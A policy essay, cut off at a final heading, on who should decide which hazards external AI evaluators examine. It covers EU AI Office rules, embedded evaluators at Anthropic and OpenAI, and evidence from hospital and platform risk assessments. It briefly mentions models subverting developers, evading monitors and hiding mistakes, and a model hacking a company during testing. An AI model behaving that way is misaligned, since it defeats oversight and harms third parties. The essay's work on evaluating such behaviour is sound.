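The AI Office is trying to make the choice of evaluators more consistent. On 15 July 2026, it held an online workshop where experts from 19 organisations discussed its proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. On 21 October, the European Commission published a report on the workshop and its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which describes much the same standard of independence as the Code.

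Participants liked the proposal overall, but asked for clarifications and suggested ways to score financial and management independence. The AI Office answered their concerns in the report and noted that its views may change as the field develops. A scoring system would help if it stopped developers from choosing an inexperienced firm or a friendly one, but it would not change what the chosen evaluator examines.

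The workshop dealt with evaluators whom developers engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) explicitly excluded the experts whom the Commission can appoint for its own evaluations. Those experts are in a much stronger position. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks at Union level, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The AI Office could therefore study a systemic risk that appears on no developer's list.

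The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the technical means developers must use to give access for these evaluations. In its comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed a provision covering the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The AI Office could therefore do something close to embedded evaluation without the company's consent, if it had enough staff.

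### Inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. The broader arrangement with METR followed on 15 October. Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

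The METR team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The company generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter. The team is also kept separate from the rest of METR, so colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot read the team's material.

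METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted content. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks.

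The METR deal belongs to a system with three tiers:

- In the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.
- The top tier adds access similar to an employee's. METR was its only member in October.

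Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank cannot choose its regulator.

METR can report on Anthropic's practices, so it could presumably criticise how the company identifies risks and point out any it has missed. This gives it considerably more freedom than an evaluator has under Appendix 3.5. METR's own expertise will also limit what it finds. Six people who specialise in autonomous agents may be very good at noticing that a model is evading its monitors, but may have no particular reason to examine how it talks to someone with an eating disorder.

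### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. They will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. All four projects concern the alignment of models or the safeguards around them. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

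- **Apollo Research** will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims, for example that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. It will publish two reports and can list questions it was unable to assess.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run it sets its own priorities. A broader project on monitoring depends on further agreement about the scope.
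- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

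Transluce comes closest to checking whether OpenAI has overlooked a hazard, because reviewing the coverage of alignment tests includes asking what they leave out. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as hoping that evaluators will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". But a review of alignment tests would probably not reveal a gap in OpenAI's work on other risks, such as manipulation by human propagandists.

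OpenAI acknowledged that its work with METR is narrower than METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misalignment and had asked to analyse internal incidents. Under the agreement, METR can choose where to look inside one training run but may be unable to examine a similar problem in another.

Rules about what evaluators can publish may also keep hazards hidden. Suppose an OpenAI engineer informally tells Apollo that nobody has tested a certain safeguard. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what information was withheld.

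thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. On the published terms he seems right that this falls well short of an employee's access. OpenAI calls it a first phase, so later agreements could still close the gap.

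Evaluators' relations with a developer's staff may matter as much as their contracts. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to share concerns with evaluators, and such concerns are among the main things an embedded evaluator can learn that an outsider cannot.

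### Who should decide what assessors examine?

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would leave most of the decision to its members. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), developers engage outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It describes three uses for them:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's work, for instance by repeating a test or reviewing the argument that a model is safe.
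- Robustness means testing the developer's safety claims with methods that the assessor chooses.
- Supplementation means adding staff or specialist knowledge that the developer lacks.

A virologist reviewing a developer's test could point out that it measures textbook knowledge and ignores laboratory skills. The Forum encourages reviewers to look for such gaps. But the virologist starts from an existing assessment or a task the developer has set. None of the three uses includes an independent search for risks the developer has never assessed.

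The Forum has practical reasons for its approach. Few organisations can do this work, and a developer usually knows which of its models are approaching a dangerous threshold. An evaluator with complete freedom might spend a month on a model the company is about to abandon. These are good reasons to let developers advise on priorities, but weaker reasons to let them make the final decision.

Evaluators have asked for more control. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that the public be told about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would help set the scope because employees could suggest hazards that appear in no document. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators also published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture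 would have difficulty meeting that condition because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

interface wants the AI Office to accredit evaluators and oversee them actively. Accreditation could give developers more confidence to share sensitive information, which would remove one of their reasons for keeping assessments narrow.

The AI Office has now taken up the question of scope. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation. It refers applicants to a white paper by the research organisation GovAI, principles from Apollo Research, and minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum.

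The call includes questions about how the two sides could define the scope of an assessment, expand it during the work, and resolve disputes about it. Such a dispute could arise under OpenAI's agreement with METR. Suppose METR finds that agents in the selected training run hide their mistakes, and suspects that they learned to do so in an earlier run. METR would need data from that earlier run to find the cause. OpenAI might agree at once to provide it, or might reply that the request falls outside the contract.

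A neutral body could settle such a dispute, and in the EU the AI Office would be an obvious choice. Publishing every refusal would be simpler. It would make a pattern of refusals visible, though it would not force a company to open its files. The Commission asks whether evaluators should have the right to report which access a developer granted and which it refused, and how reports should explain the effect of redactions on their conclusions.

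A wider scope also makes measurement harder. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become more variable as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system, and then to many interacting agents. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings in which researchers test. An evaluator who looks at everything may therefore find more hazards but measure each of them less reliably. This is a reason to search broadly first and then carefully measure whatever the search finds.

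### When the test does the damage

Outside testing can also harm uninvolved people. CNN reported in August 2026 that a model from Meta had hacked another company during testing, and that Meta blamed a partner's misconfiguration. Developers' own tests carry the same danger, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

Cybersecurity tests are especially risky because the evaluator asks a capable model to attack something, often with fewer safeguards than the public version has. If one network setting is wrong, the model may not be able to tell a practice target from a real company. Somebody therefore has to analyse the risks of the test as well as those of the model. When a partner builds the test environment, the developer may not know the network, and the partner has less experience than the developer of what the model can do.

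The *Code of Practice* addresses part of this problem. Evaluators need appropriate security procedures, and developers must consider the security risks of giving them deeper access. After release, evaluators lose their protection against retaliation if they intentionally use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety. That rule would do little to prevent a misconfigured network, which is usually an accident. A developer and its evaluator could reduce the danger by checking the test environment together before running the least protected version of the model, and by agreeing who will stop the test if the model gets out of that environment.

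## Do developers know the hazards best?

Developers know more than anyone else about how their models work, but they often know less about the people a model could hurt or the criminals who might use it. Their knowledge is a good reason to let them write the first list of hazards, but not a sufficient reason to let them decide when the list is complete.

The most detailed case for leaving the choice to companies comes from research on management-based regulation. Such regulation requires a company to study its own risks and plan how to deal with them, but the regulator doesn't prescribe the method or the result. According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), nearly all Western regulation of AI so far, mandatory or voluntary, is of this kind.

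In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI law should rely mainly on a duty to manage risks. They compare fixed rules to a highway guardrail, which helps only if its builders know where the road goes. They compare a duty to manage risks to a dog's leash, which leaves the animal some freedom as long as a person holds the other end. Under their scheme, a company would write a plan recording what its AI system is for, how people use it and how it could cause harm. It would then act on the plan, check the results and keep the plan up to date.

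Supporters of developer choice rely on four arguments, which concern knowledge, speed, responsibility and secrecy.

### Knowledge of the model

The argument that developers know the hazards best is that finding a hazard takes detailed information about the model, and developers have most of that information in their training data, internal tests and records of use. Coglianese and Crum accordingly warn that regulators can have less information than developers.

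Two examples show what insiders can see. Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which the company abandoned, recommended too many men because it had learned from past applications that came overwhelmingly from men. Someone who knew the training data could have suspected the problem before the first test, but a rejected applicant would have seen only the rejection. Microsoft reported after the first week of its Bing chatbot that conversations of 15 or more questions could make the model respond in unintended ways. An outsider could have discovered this, but only Microsoft could see how many people had conversations that long.

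The best reply is that a hazard depends on the world as well as on the model. Coglianese and Crum describe how a model that looks for disease in chest X-rays might learn to rely on the time stamp in the corner of the scan instead of the chest. Its engineers might see only excellent test scores, but a radiologist who could see which part of the image the model relied on would know at once that something was wrong.

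They also recount the case of a 14-year-old girl who took her own life after social media platforms had recommended posts about suicide and self-harm to her. The platforms' own software had selected the posts, but it was a child psychologist who told the coroner how disturbing they were. He said he had lost weeks of sleep from viewing them.

A developer can share its information with external assessors, as METR's work inside Anthropic shows, so part of its advantage depends on how much it agrees to share. Information inside a company also does not always reach the people who need it, as OpenAI found with the early warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

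### Speed

AI systems and their uses change quickly, and a developer can revise its own list of hazards much faster than a parliament can amend a law. Coglianese and Crum point out that regulation works by generalising about a fairly stable group of products with well-understood problems, and AI systems are not such a group. For instance, if legislators banned developers from using race as a variable, a model could still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race. A developer that noticed this could add the hazard to its list the same day, whereas legislators would have to amend the ban. The European Commission's long delay in publishing hazard lists for cosmetic fillers and similar products also supports this argument.

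But a developer can remove a hazard from its list as easily as it can add one, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its list. A regulator or an outside evaluator could also propose a new hazard within days, without waiting for parliament, if the developer had to respond.

Slow, fixed rules also work well for hazards that hardly change. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, credit traditional environmental regulation with helping to reduce many large and obvious problems. Coglianese and Crum would likewise accept some fixed rules for AI. For example, the law could require chatbots to give details of a crisis hotline to users who ask how to harm themselves, rather than let developers decide whether that hazard belongs on their lists.

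### Responsibility

The argument from responsibility is that a company that creates a risk should have to find it. If several parties share the task, each may assume that another has done it, and after an accident they can blame one another. Coglianese and Crum add that companies should keep watching their systems. Nobody has to stand beside a guardrail once it is up, and a company that only had to follow somebody else's rules might similarly neglect to keep watch. Teichmann proposes assigning duties to whoever controls and can foresee a risk, which would also give many of those duties to the developer.

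This is a strong argument for making the developer search for hazards, but others can add to its findings without taking over its duty. For example, the maker of a cosmetic filler remains responsible for the risk analysis even though the Commission supplies part of the list of hazards.

Giving the developer sole control over the list of hazards could make responsibility less clear. After an accident, the company could say that it had followed its plan and that the plan did not cover this hazard. Critics would then have to show that a competent company would have included the hazard, which is difficult if the company's own list is the only standard.

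### Secrecy

Some hazard information could help an attacker. The heading "biological weapons" reveals very little, but a scenario that records which laboratory step a model explains best could be useful to someone stuck on that step. Developers also want to protect commercial secrets, such as model architecture. On this view, a small group inside the company should identify the risks because every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

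However, people can contribute to a list without reading all of it. A virologist can suggest a dangerous laboratory step without seeing how well the model explains it, and the developer can test the suggestion in private. For nuclear weapons, the developer is the outsider, because it cannot fully study them without access to classified information. Secrecy is therefore a reason to choose contributors carefully and limit what each one sees. There is almost no reason for secrecy about hazards such as discrimination or harm to users' mental health, because a published scenario would give an attacker little help.

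### What happened when companies had to plan

Management-based laws are much older than general-purpose AI, so researchers have studied their results. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, examined laws on toxic chemicals that 14 American states adopted in the 1990s. The laws required factories to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk.

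Bennear followed just over 31,000 factories across the United States and compared those under the new laws with the rest. An invented example shows why the comparison is necessary. If factories in a state with such a law cut their releases from 100 tonnes to 60, the law may not deserve credit for all 40 tonnes, because factories elsewhere may have cut theirs from 100 to 75 over the same period. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two reductions:

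(100 − 60) − (100 − 75) = 15 tonnes.

Factories under these laws reduced their total releases more than other factories did. They were also more likely to prevent pollution at its source, as a paint factory does when it switches to a less toxic solvent. So compulsory planning seems able to change what companies do, even when nobody tells them which changes to make.

The result depends on figures the factories reported themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of similar state programmes, warns that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A factory that expects no checks may report a reduction it did not make.

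A more important limit of Bennear's study is that the government had already identified the hazards. The factories reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register with its own list of chemicals, and worked out how to release less of them. The study is therefore good evidence for letting companies choose their remedies, but much weaker evidence for letting them decide which hazards to address.

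Food safety comes closer, because food companies have to analyze the hazards of their own production, using a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A juice maker, for example, has to identify where bacteria could get into the juice and which steps can stop them. Coglianese and Crum report that foodborne illness decreased after such rules took effect, citing an evaluation of the American juice rule by Minor and Parrett. Illness is a more convincing measure than a company's own report, because patients and their doctors are independent of the company. But scientists already knew a great deal about bacteria in food, so the companies were looking for known hazards in a familiar kind of product.

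Prescriptive rules do not always work better, since a regulator can write detailed rules and still get a disappointing result. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* examines the technology-based standards that the US Environmental Protection Agency set for toxic air pollution. Pulp and paper mills reduced their emissions by less than the agency had projected. Oil refineries, drug factories and makers of wooden furniture achieved little or no additional reduction. The study does not directly compare the two kinds of regulation.

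Planning also achieves little if companies do it only on paper. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms may "go through the motions", and they want regulators or other outsiders to audit the plans. They discuss a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. This is speculation after the event, but it shows that they expect a reviewer to point out situations the company has not thought about enough.

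Many hazard analyses never begin when nobody is required to do them. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a hospital study of care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 topics for hazard analysis over six months and completed eight. Seven lapsed because the participants had no time, and three because the person in charge of the unit or process, who always made the decision, thought the analysis unnecessary. Those three decisions may have been right, but nobody could check them without an analysis.

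### Two teams, two lists

If knowing a system well were enough to list all its hazards, two well-informed teams should produce much the same list. Researchers have tested this in hospitals with failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers developed for industries such as aerospace. A team maps a process step by step, asks how each step could fail, and scores each failure for severity, probability and how easily someone would notice it.

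In 2009, two teams from hospitals in the same English health trust separately analysed how their staff used two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams divided the process into similar steps, from starting the drug to stopping it. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists. Together the teams had found

50 + 50 − 17 = 83 different failures,

so each had missed 33 that the other had found.

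The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many failures both teams missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34 per cent. If it also found 34 per cent of all the failures that exist, its own 50 would imply a total of

50 / 0.34 ≈ 147.

On that estimate, about 64 failures were on neither list. The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. Some failures are obvious to everyone, which makes the estimate too low, but it could be too high if the teams described the same failure in different words. The exact total is therefore unreliable, but it would be unwise to treat either list as nearly complete.

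In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) then compared the lists with the trust's own incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, 13 were of a type that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven involved missed doses and two involved prescriptions for the wrong route (the way a drug enters the body). Neither team had listed missed doses, although they were the most commonly reported failure.

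Shebl and colleagues also showed the results to staff who had not taken part. Only three of the 56 people they contacted sent comments. One, a senior doctor, pointed out that the teams had left out important failures, including failures in checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

The sample is small, and staff probably report only some incidents. But the result is still a problem for the argument from knowledge, because professionals from the hospitals themselves overlooked a common failure even though their own trust's database contained reports of it. Shebl and colleagues conclude that such teams probably need sources of information besides their own experience.

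Two teams can produce lists that are much more alike. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021) had two teams of pharmacists study how a hospital in Sri Lanka dispensed medicines. One team listed 48 failures and the other 42. Of the 90 entries, 69 described failures that both teams had found.

The similarity of the teams may explain much of this. All the members were pharmacists in the same department, they had attended the same safety workshop, and the same researcher led both sets of meetings. Even so, each team noticed a problem that the other missed. One realised that leaflets might not be available in some languages, such as Tamil, and the other that written directions are useless to a patient who cannot read. Neither team included a patient, who might have noticed both problems.

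Agreement between similar people is weak evidence that a list of risks is complete. Two groups of engineers at the same AI company may produce nearly identical lists because they have read the same papers and worked on the same incidents. A nurse, a fraud investigator or a teacher would be more likely to add a new risk.

### Seven teams and an ammonia store

The most encouraging evidence for outside analysts comes from the chemical industry. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes an EU project in which seven expert teams analysed the same ammonia store. The teams came from organisations such as the British safety regulator and the consultancy Det Norske Veritas. They received documents about the plant, could visit it once and could question its staff.

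The teams chose accident scenarios that differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events. People from outside a company can therefore find its main hazards if they have enough information and know the technology. An AI model with new abilities would be a harder test, because ammonia is a familiar danger and chemical engineers already know to worry about tanks and pipes.

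The teams agreed much less about how often each accident would happen. In one scenario, the connection between an ammonia truck and its unloading arm fails. The six teams that gave figures for this scenario had estimates ranging from 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per year (about once in 6.7 million years) to 3.7 × 10⁻³ per year (about once in 270 years), a roughly 25,000-fold difference.

Part of the difference came from which causes the teams included. The team with the highest figure considered causes such as excessive movement of the arm, and these dominated its estimate. A team that leaves out an important cause can make an accident look extremely unlikely, even if its arithmetic is correct. Most of the teams that gave figures still ranked the scenarios in a similar order, so their estimates were more useful for setting priorities than for deciding whether the plant was safe enough.

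None of these studies compares a manufacturer's list with one by independent outsiders, so they cannot show which would be better. They also concern processes with a fixed sequence of steps or plants with a known layout. Developers of general-purpose models have no such sequence or layout to work from, so their lists probably depend even more on who draws them up.

### The first list and the last word

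The arguments from knowledge and speed both support letting the developer write the first list of hazards, because it can use test results that outsiders have not seen and can start early. The argument from responsibility implies that writing this list is a duty, so a developer should not be able to wait for a regulator to tell it what to look for.

A British radiotherapy centre divided the work in a similar way. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, one person listed 34 possible failures in lung treatment. A meeting of staff from several professions then removed two and added four, so 32 of the final 36 entries came from the original list. Correcting a draft was probably easier for the others than writing a list from scratch.

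The same arguments do not justify giving the developer the final decision, even if it has no wish to hide anything. The hospital teams had every reason to find failures in their own wards but still missed a common one. Speed matters when adding a hazard to the list, but a developer can usually wait a few days for a second opinion before removing one. Secrecy might justify keeping the final decision inside the company if no trustworthy outsider could see the evidence, but governments and evaluators already handle sensitive material.

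There is a better argument for giving the developer the last word, which is that somebody has to be able to say no. Coglianese and Crum mention a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that contains more than 1,000 AI risks. If outsiders could add all of them to a developer's list, and each needed 20 working days of testing, the work would take

1,000 × 20 = 20,000 working days,

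or about 80 years for a single team that works 250 days a year. Many of the risks would overlap and some would need no test of the model, so the real figure would be lower. But a list that nobody can shorten would leave the most dangerous risks with too little attention.

The developer should therefore be able to argue that a hazard is trivial, irrelevant to its model or already listed under another name, but someone else can still decide whether the argument is good enough. Even Coglianese and Crum, who want companies to do most of the planning, would let regulators demand more from a company whose system has caused problems before. They suggest measures such as more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results and, in some cases, requiring the company to get the regulator's approval for its plan.

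## Does the developer's stake in the result distort the choice of hazards?

A developer has a financial reason to keep its list of hazards short. Every hazard it lists means more tests and may delay the release, while much of the harm those tests prevent would have fallen on other people. Even when developers mean well, separate lists make them hard to compare, and deciding which harms count is partly a value judgement that the public has some right to make.

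Outsiders rarely see which hazards an AI developer considered and rejected, so most of the evidence comes from other fields. Large online platforms have listed their own risks under EU law since 2023, and researchers in India have tested what happens when factories no longer choose their own pollution auditors.

### Who pays for the delay and who pays for the harm

Suppose that testing for one hazard would delay a model by a month and cost its developer €40 million in lost sales. Without the test, there is a 20 per cent chance that the model will cause €500 million of harm, so the expected harm is

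20% × €500 million = €100 million.

Suppose a test costs €40 million and would prevent €100 million of harm. The test is worth running, but a developer that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm would spend €40 million to save €10 million. It would do better financially by leaving the hazard off its list. The same problem can arise when a company bears the full cost of a test but only part of the harm.

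Liability and reputation, however, give the developer reasons to test. In this example, the developer would gain from testing if it expected to pay more than 40 per cent of the damage. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) call for laws that clearly assign responsibility for harm caused by advanced AI. They also suggest that insurers could charge less to companies with credible outside assessments, though they admit this is difficult because the risks are systemic and global.

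Both pressures work best when the harm is sudden and easy to trace. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company has logs that show when it happened and lawyers who can bring a claim. A teenager who sleeps badly after months of talking to a chatbot may never connect the two, and a court would struggle to separate the chatbot's effect from other influences. Liability is therefore probably weakest for the slow, scattered harms that developers' lists already tend to omit.

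The risk of litigation could discourage a company from writing a hazard down, since a claimant could later show the document to a court. In the United States, litigation against TikTok led to the release of internal documents about its screen-time tools. According to the Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), the documents show that TikTok's own teams expected the tools to do little about harmful use by minors.

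### What platforms left out

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to identify and assess their own systemic risks every year, and again before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The requirement applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search.

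The law names four areas that every assessment must cover:

- illegal content
- fundamental rights
- civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and physical and mental well-being.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes this list as non-exhaustive, so a platform can have systemic risks that the law does not name.

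Nineteen services published their first assessments in late 2024. The Knight Georgetown Institute welcomed them as the first reports by major platforms on how they might contribute to such risks. But it found that many of the assessments concentrated on what users post and said little about how the platform's own design affects people.

Snapchat's assessment spent seven pages on physical and mental well-being, mostly on harmful content. It did not address whether disappearing messages encourage excessive use, or whether a feature that recommends adults to minors leads to unwanted contact. Facebook's 95-page report used the term "problematic use" once, according to the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025). X, formerly Twitter, acknowledged that heavy use of social media may increase the risk of depression and self-harm.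 Its remedy was a ban on posts that encourage suicide or self-harm, which does very little to reduce heavy use.

If the platforms' financial interests influenced their lists of risks, one would expect the lists to emphasise what users do over how the platforms are designed. A platform can blame its users for a harmful post and delete it, but a feature that keeps people scrolling also earns advertising money. X's definition of its risks, for example, stressed that "bad actors" misuse the service. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) criticises this emphasis for shifting responsibility away from the company.

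But there are other explanations. Platforms have more experience with harmful content than with addictive design because they have moderated posts for years, and the European Commission had not told them which methods to use. A financial stake also doesn't always keep a hazard off the list. YouTube earns money when people keep watching, yet its assessment explicitly considered whether its features could cause behavioural addiction in children.

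Repeated assessments have not solved the problem. *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), by the non-profit legal centre ECNL, reviewed three rounds of assessments by five platforms. It found some progress, but the risk statements were still vague and the platforms paid less attention to fundamental rights than to other risks. Arning, writing for the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, found no relevant progress in how the second round dealt with civic discourse.

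The comparison with AI is fairly close. Google, Meta and Microsoft both run platforms and develop AI, and the Commission supervises both activities. AI developers also have more freedom to omit a hazard, because the DSA itself names mental well-being, while the AI Code of Practice mentions public mental health only as an example to consider. But platforms could draw on years of research into their effects, so an omission by the developer of a new kind of model may be easier to excuse. Also, most of the critics are researchers and campaigners who judged the reports against their own expectations, and none compared a platform's list with one that independent assessors had compiled from the same information.

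### Auditors whom the platforms choose and pay

Article 37 of the DSA requires each platform to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on the platform's overall compliance, according to the text quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timeframe.

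The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that many of the auditors already had relationships with the platforms.

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 reports and found that the auditors had largely checked procedure. They looked at whether a platform had documented its process and linked each risk to a remedy. In the table-saw example, such an auditor would confirm that the firm held a meeting about hazards but would not ask why the phone app is missing from its file.

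The Commission's rules require auditors to assess whether the platform has "diligently identified" its systemic risks. But Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that auditors seem mostly not to have judged the substance. EY and Meta agreed in their contract that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law, so EY used Meta's own definitions where these existed. In its audit of YouTube, EY also declined to give an opinion on the design of the algorithms, although these determine which videos people see.

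Some auditors gave no conclusion on a platform's main risk-assessment duties if the Commission was already investigating the platform, as happened with Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress. An industry group of audit firms had recommended this approach because the Commission might hold evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them.

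X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave an opinion despite an open investigation. It was the only auditor to issue negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender systems, which choose the posts each user sees. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. X then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

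X may have had other reasons for the change, and the DSA does not require a platform to keep its auditor. But other auditors can see that the one firm that criticised its client's risk assessment lost the work. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues call this danger "audit capture" in *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), meaning auditors who depend on platforms for money may produce biased results.

Payment can't fully explain the auditors' leniency on systemic risks, because the same auditors criticised their clients on other duties. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, every first-year report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. Much of the leniency probably comes from the lack of an agreed standard for a complete list of risks. Similarly, an AI evaluator can say whether a model passed a hacking test, but has no accepted way to certify that a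 developer has identified every systemic risk.

### Lists that are hard to compare

When every company designs its own assessment, a reader cannot easily tell which product is safer. Watolla found that Snapchat rated the severity of risks on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google used no scale.

Readers therefore can't tell from the ratings whether Pinterest or Facebook leaves its users more exposed. Pinterest rated illegal content as a medium risk that its safeguards reduced to low. Facebook rated child sexual abuse material at tier 5, falling to tier 2 after safeguards, and rated hate speech and copyright separately.

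Auditors do not necessarily make companies easier to compare. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* examined how auditors of eight platforms checked compliance with a duty that applies to influencer marketing. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors appeared to understand the duty differently.

A regulator can't easily compare AI developers that each write their own list of hazards. If one company lists loss of control and another lists automated AI research, the regulator first has to work out whether they mean the same thing. With a common list, it could see at once which developers had not tested for a given hazard.

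National regulators and the Commission now publish something close to a common list of systemic risks for online platforms. The national authorities that enforce the DSA meet in the European Board for Digital Services, which has to report every year on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. It published its first report in November 2025 and its second in July 2026. The second report drew on the assessments and audits of 25 services and on material from researchers, civil society groups and national authorities (European Board for Digital Services, 2026).

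The second report also covers risks that no platform had identified, if several independent experts supported them. It mentions concerns about how AI chatbots affect minors' mental well-being, a subject missing from all twelve AI safety frameworks that METR compared. The AI Office could publish a similar report on general-purpose models, so that each developer could learn what its competitors and outside researchers had found.

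But the Board's report creates no new duty. It is explicitly neither compliance guidance nor a judgement on whether any platform has complied. Watolla criticised the first edition for summarising what platforms and civil society had written, without examining which risks occurred most often or how they differed between countries.

The main objection to a common list is that companies may treat it as a checklist, and experience with the DSA gives this worry some support. The law's list was open-ended, but Watolla found that Meta was the only social media company to add a category, for deceptive and misleading behaviour. Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* found that in the second round, platforms added detail largely on topics that the law and Commission guidance emphasise, above all risks to minors. This shows that regulators can direct attention to a neglected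 risk, but also that companies may look for few risks beyond those regulators emphasise.

A shared format can also hide differences between products. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* describes Instagram's first assessment as essentially identical to Facebook's, word for word, apart from terminology, statistics and Facebook-only features. The two are easy to compare, but readers will learn very little about the dangers particular to a photo-sharing app. Solarova and colleagues warn that too much standardisation could produce rigid rules that don't suit different platforms or new algorithms.

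### Which harms count

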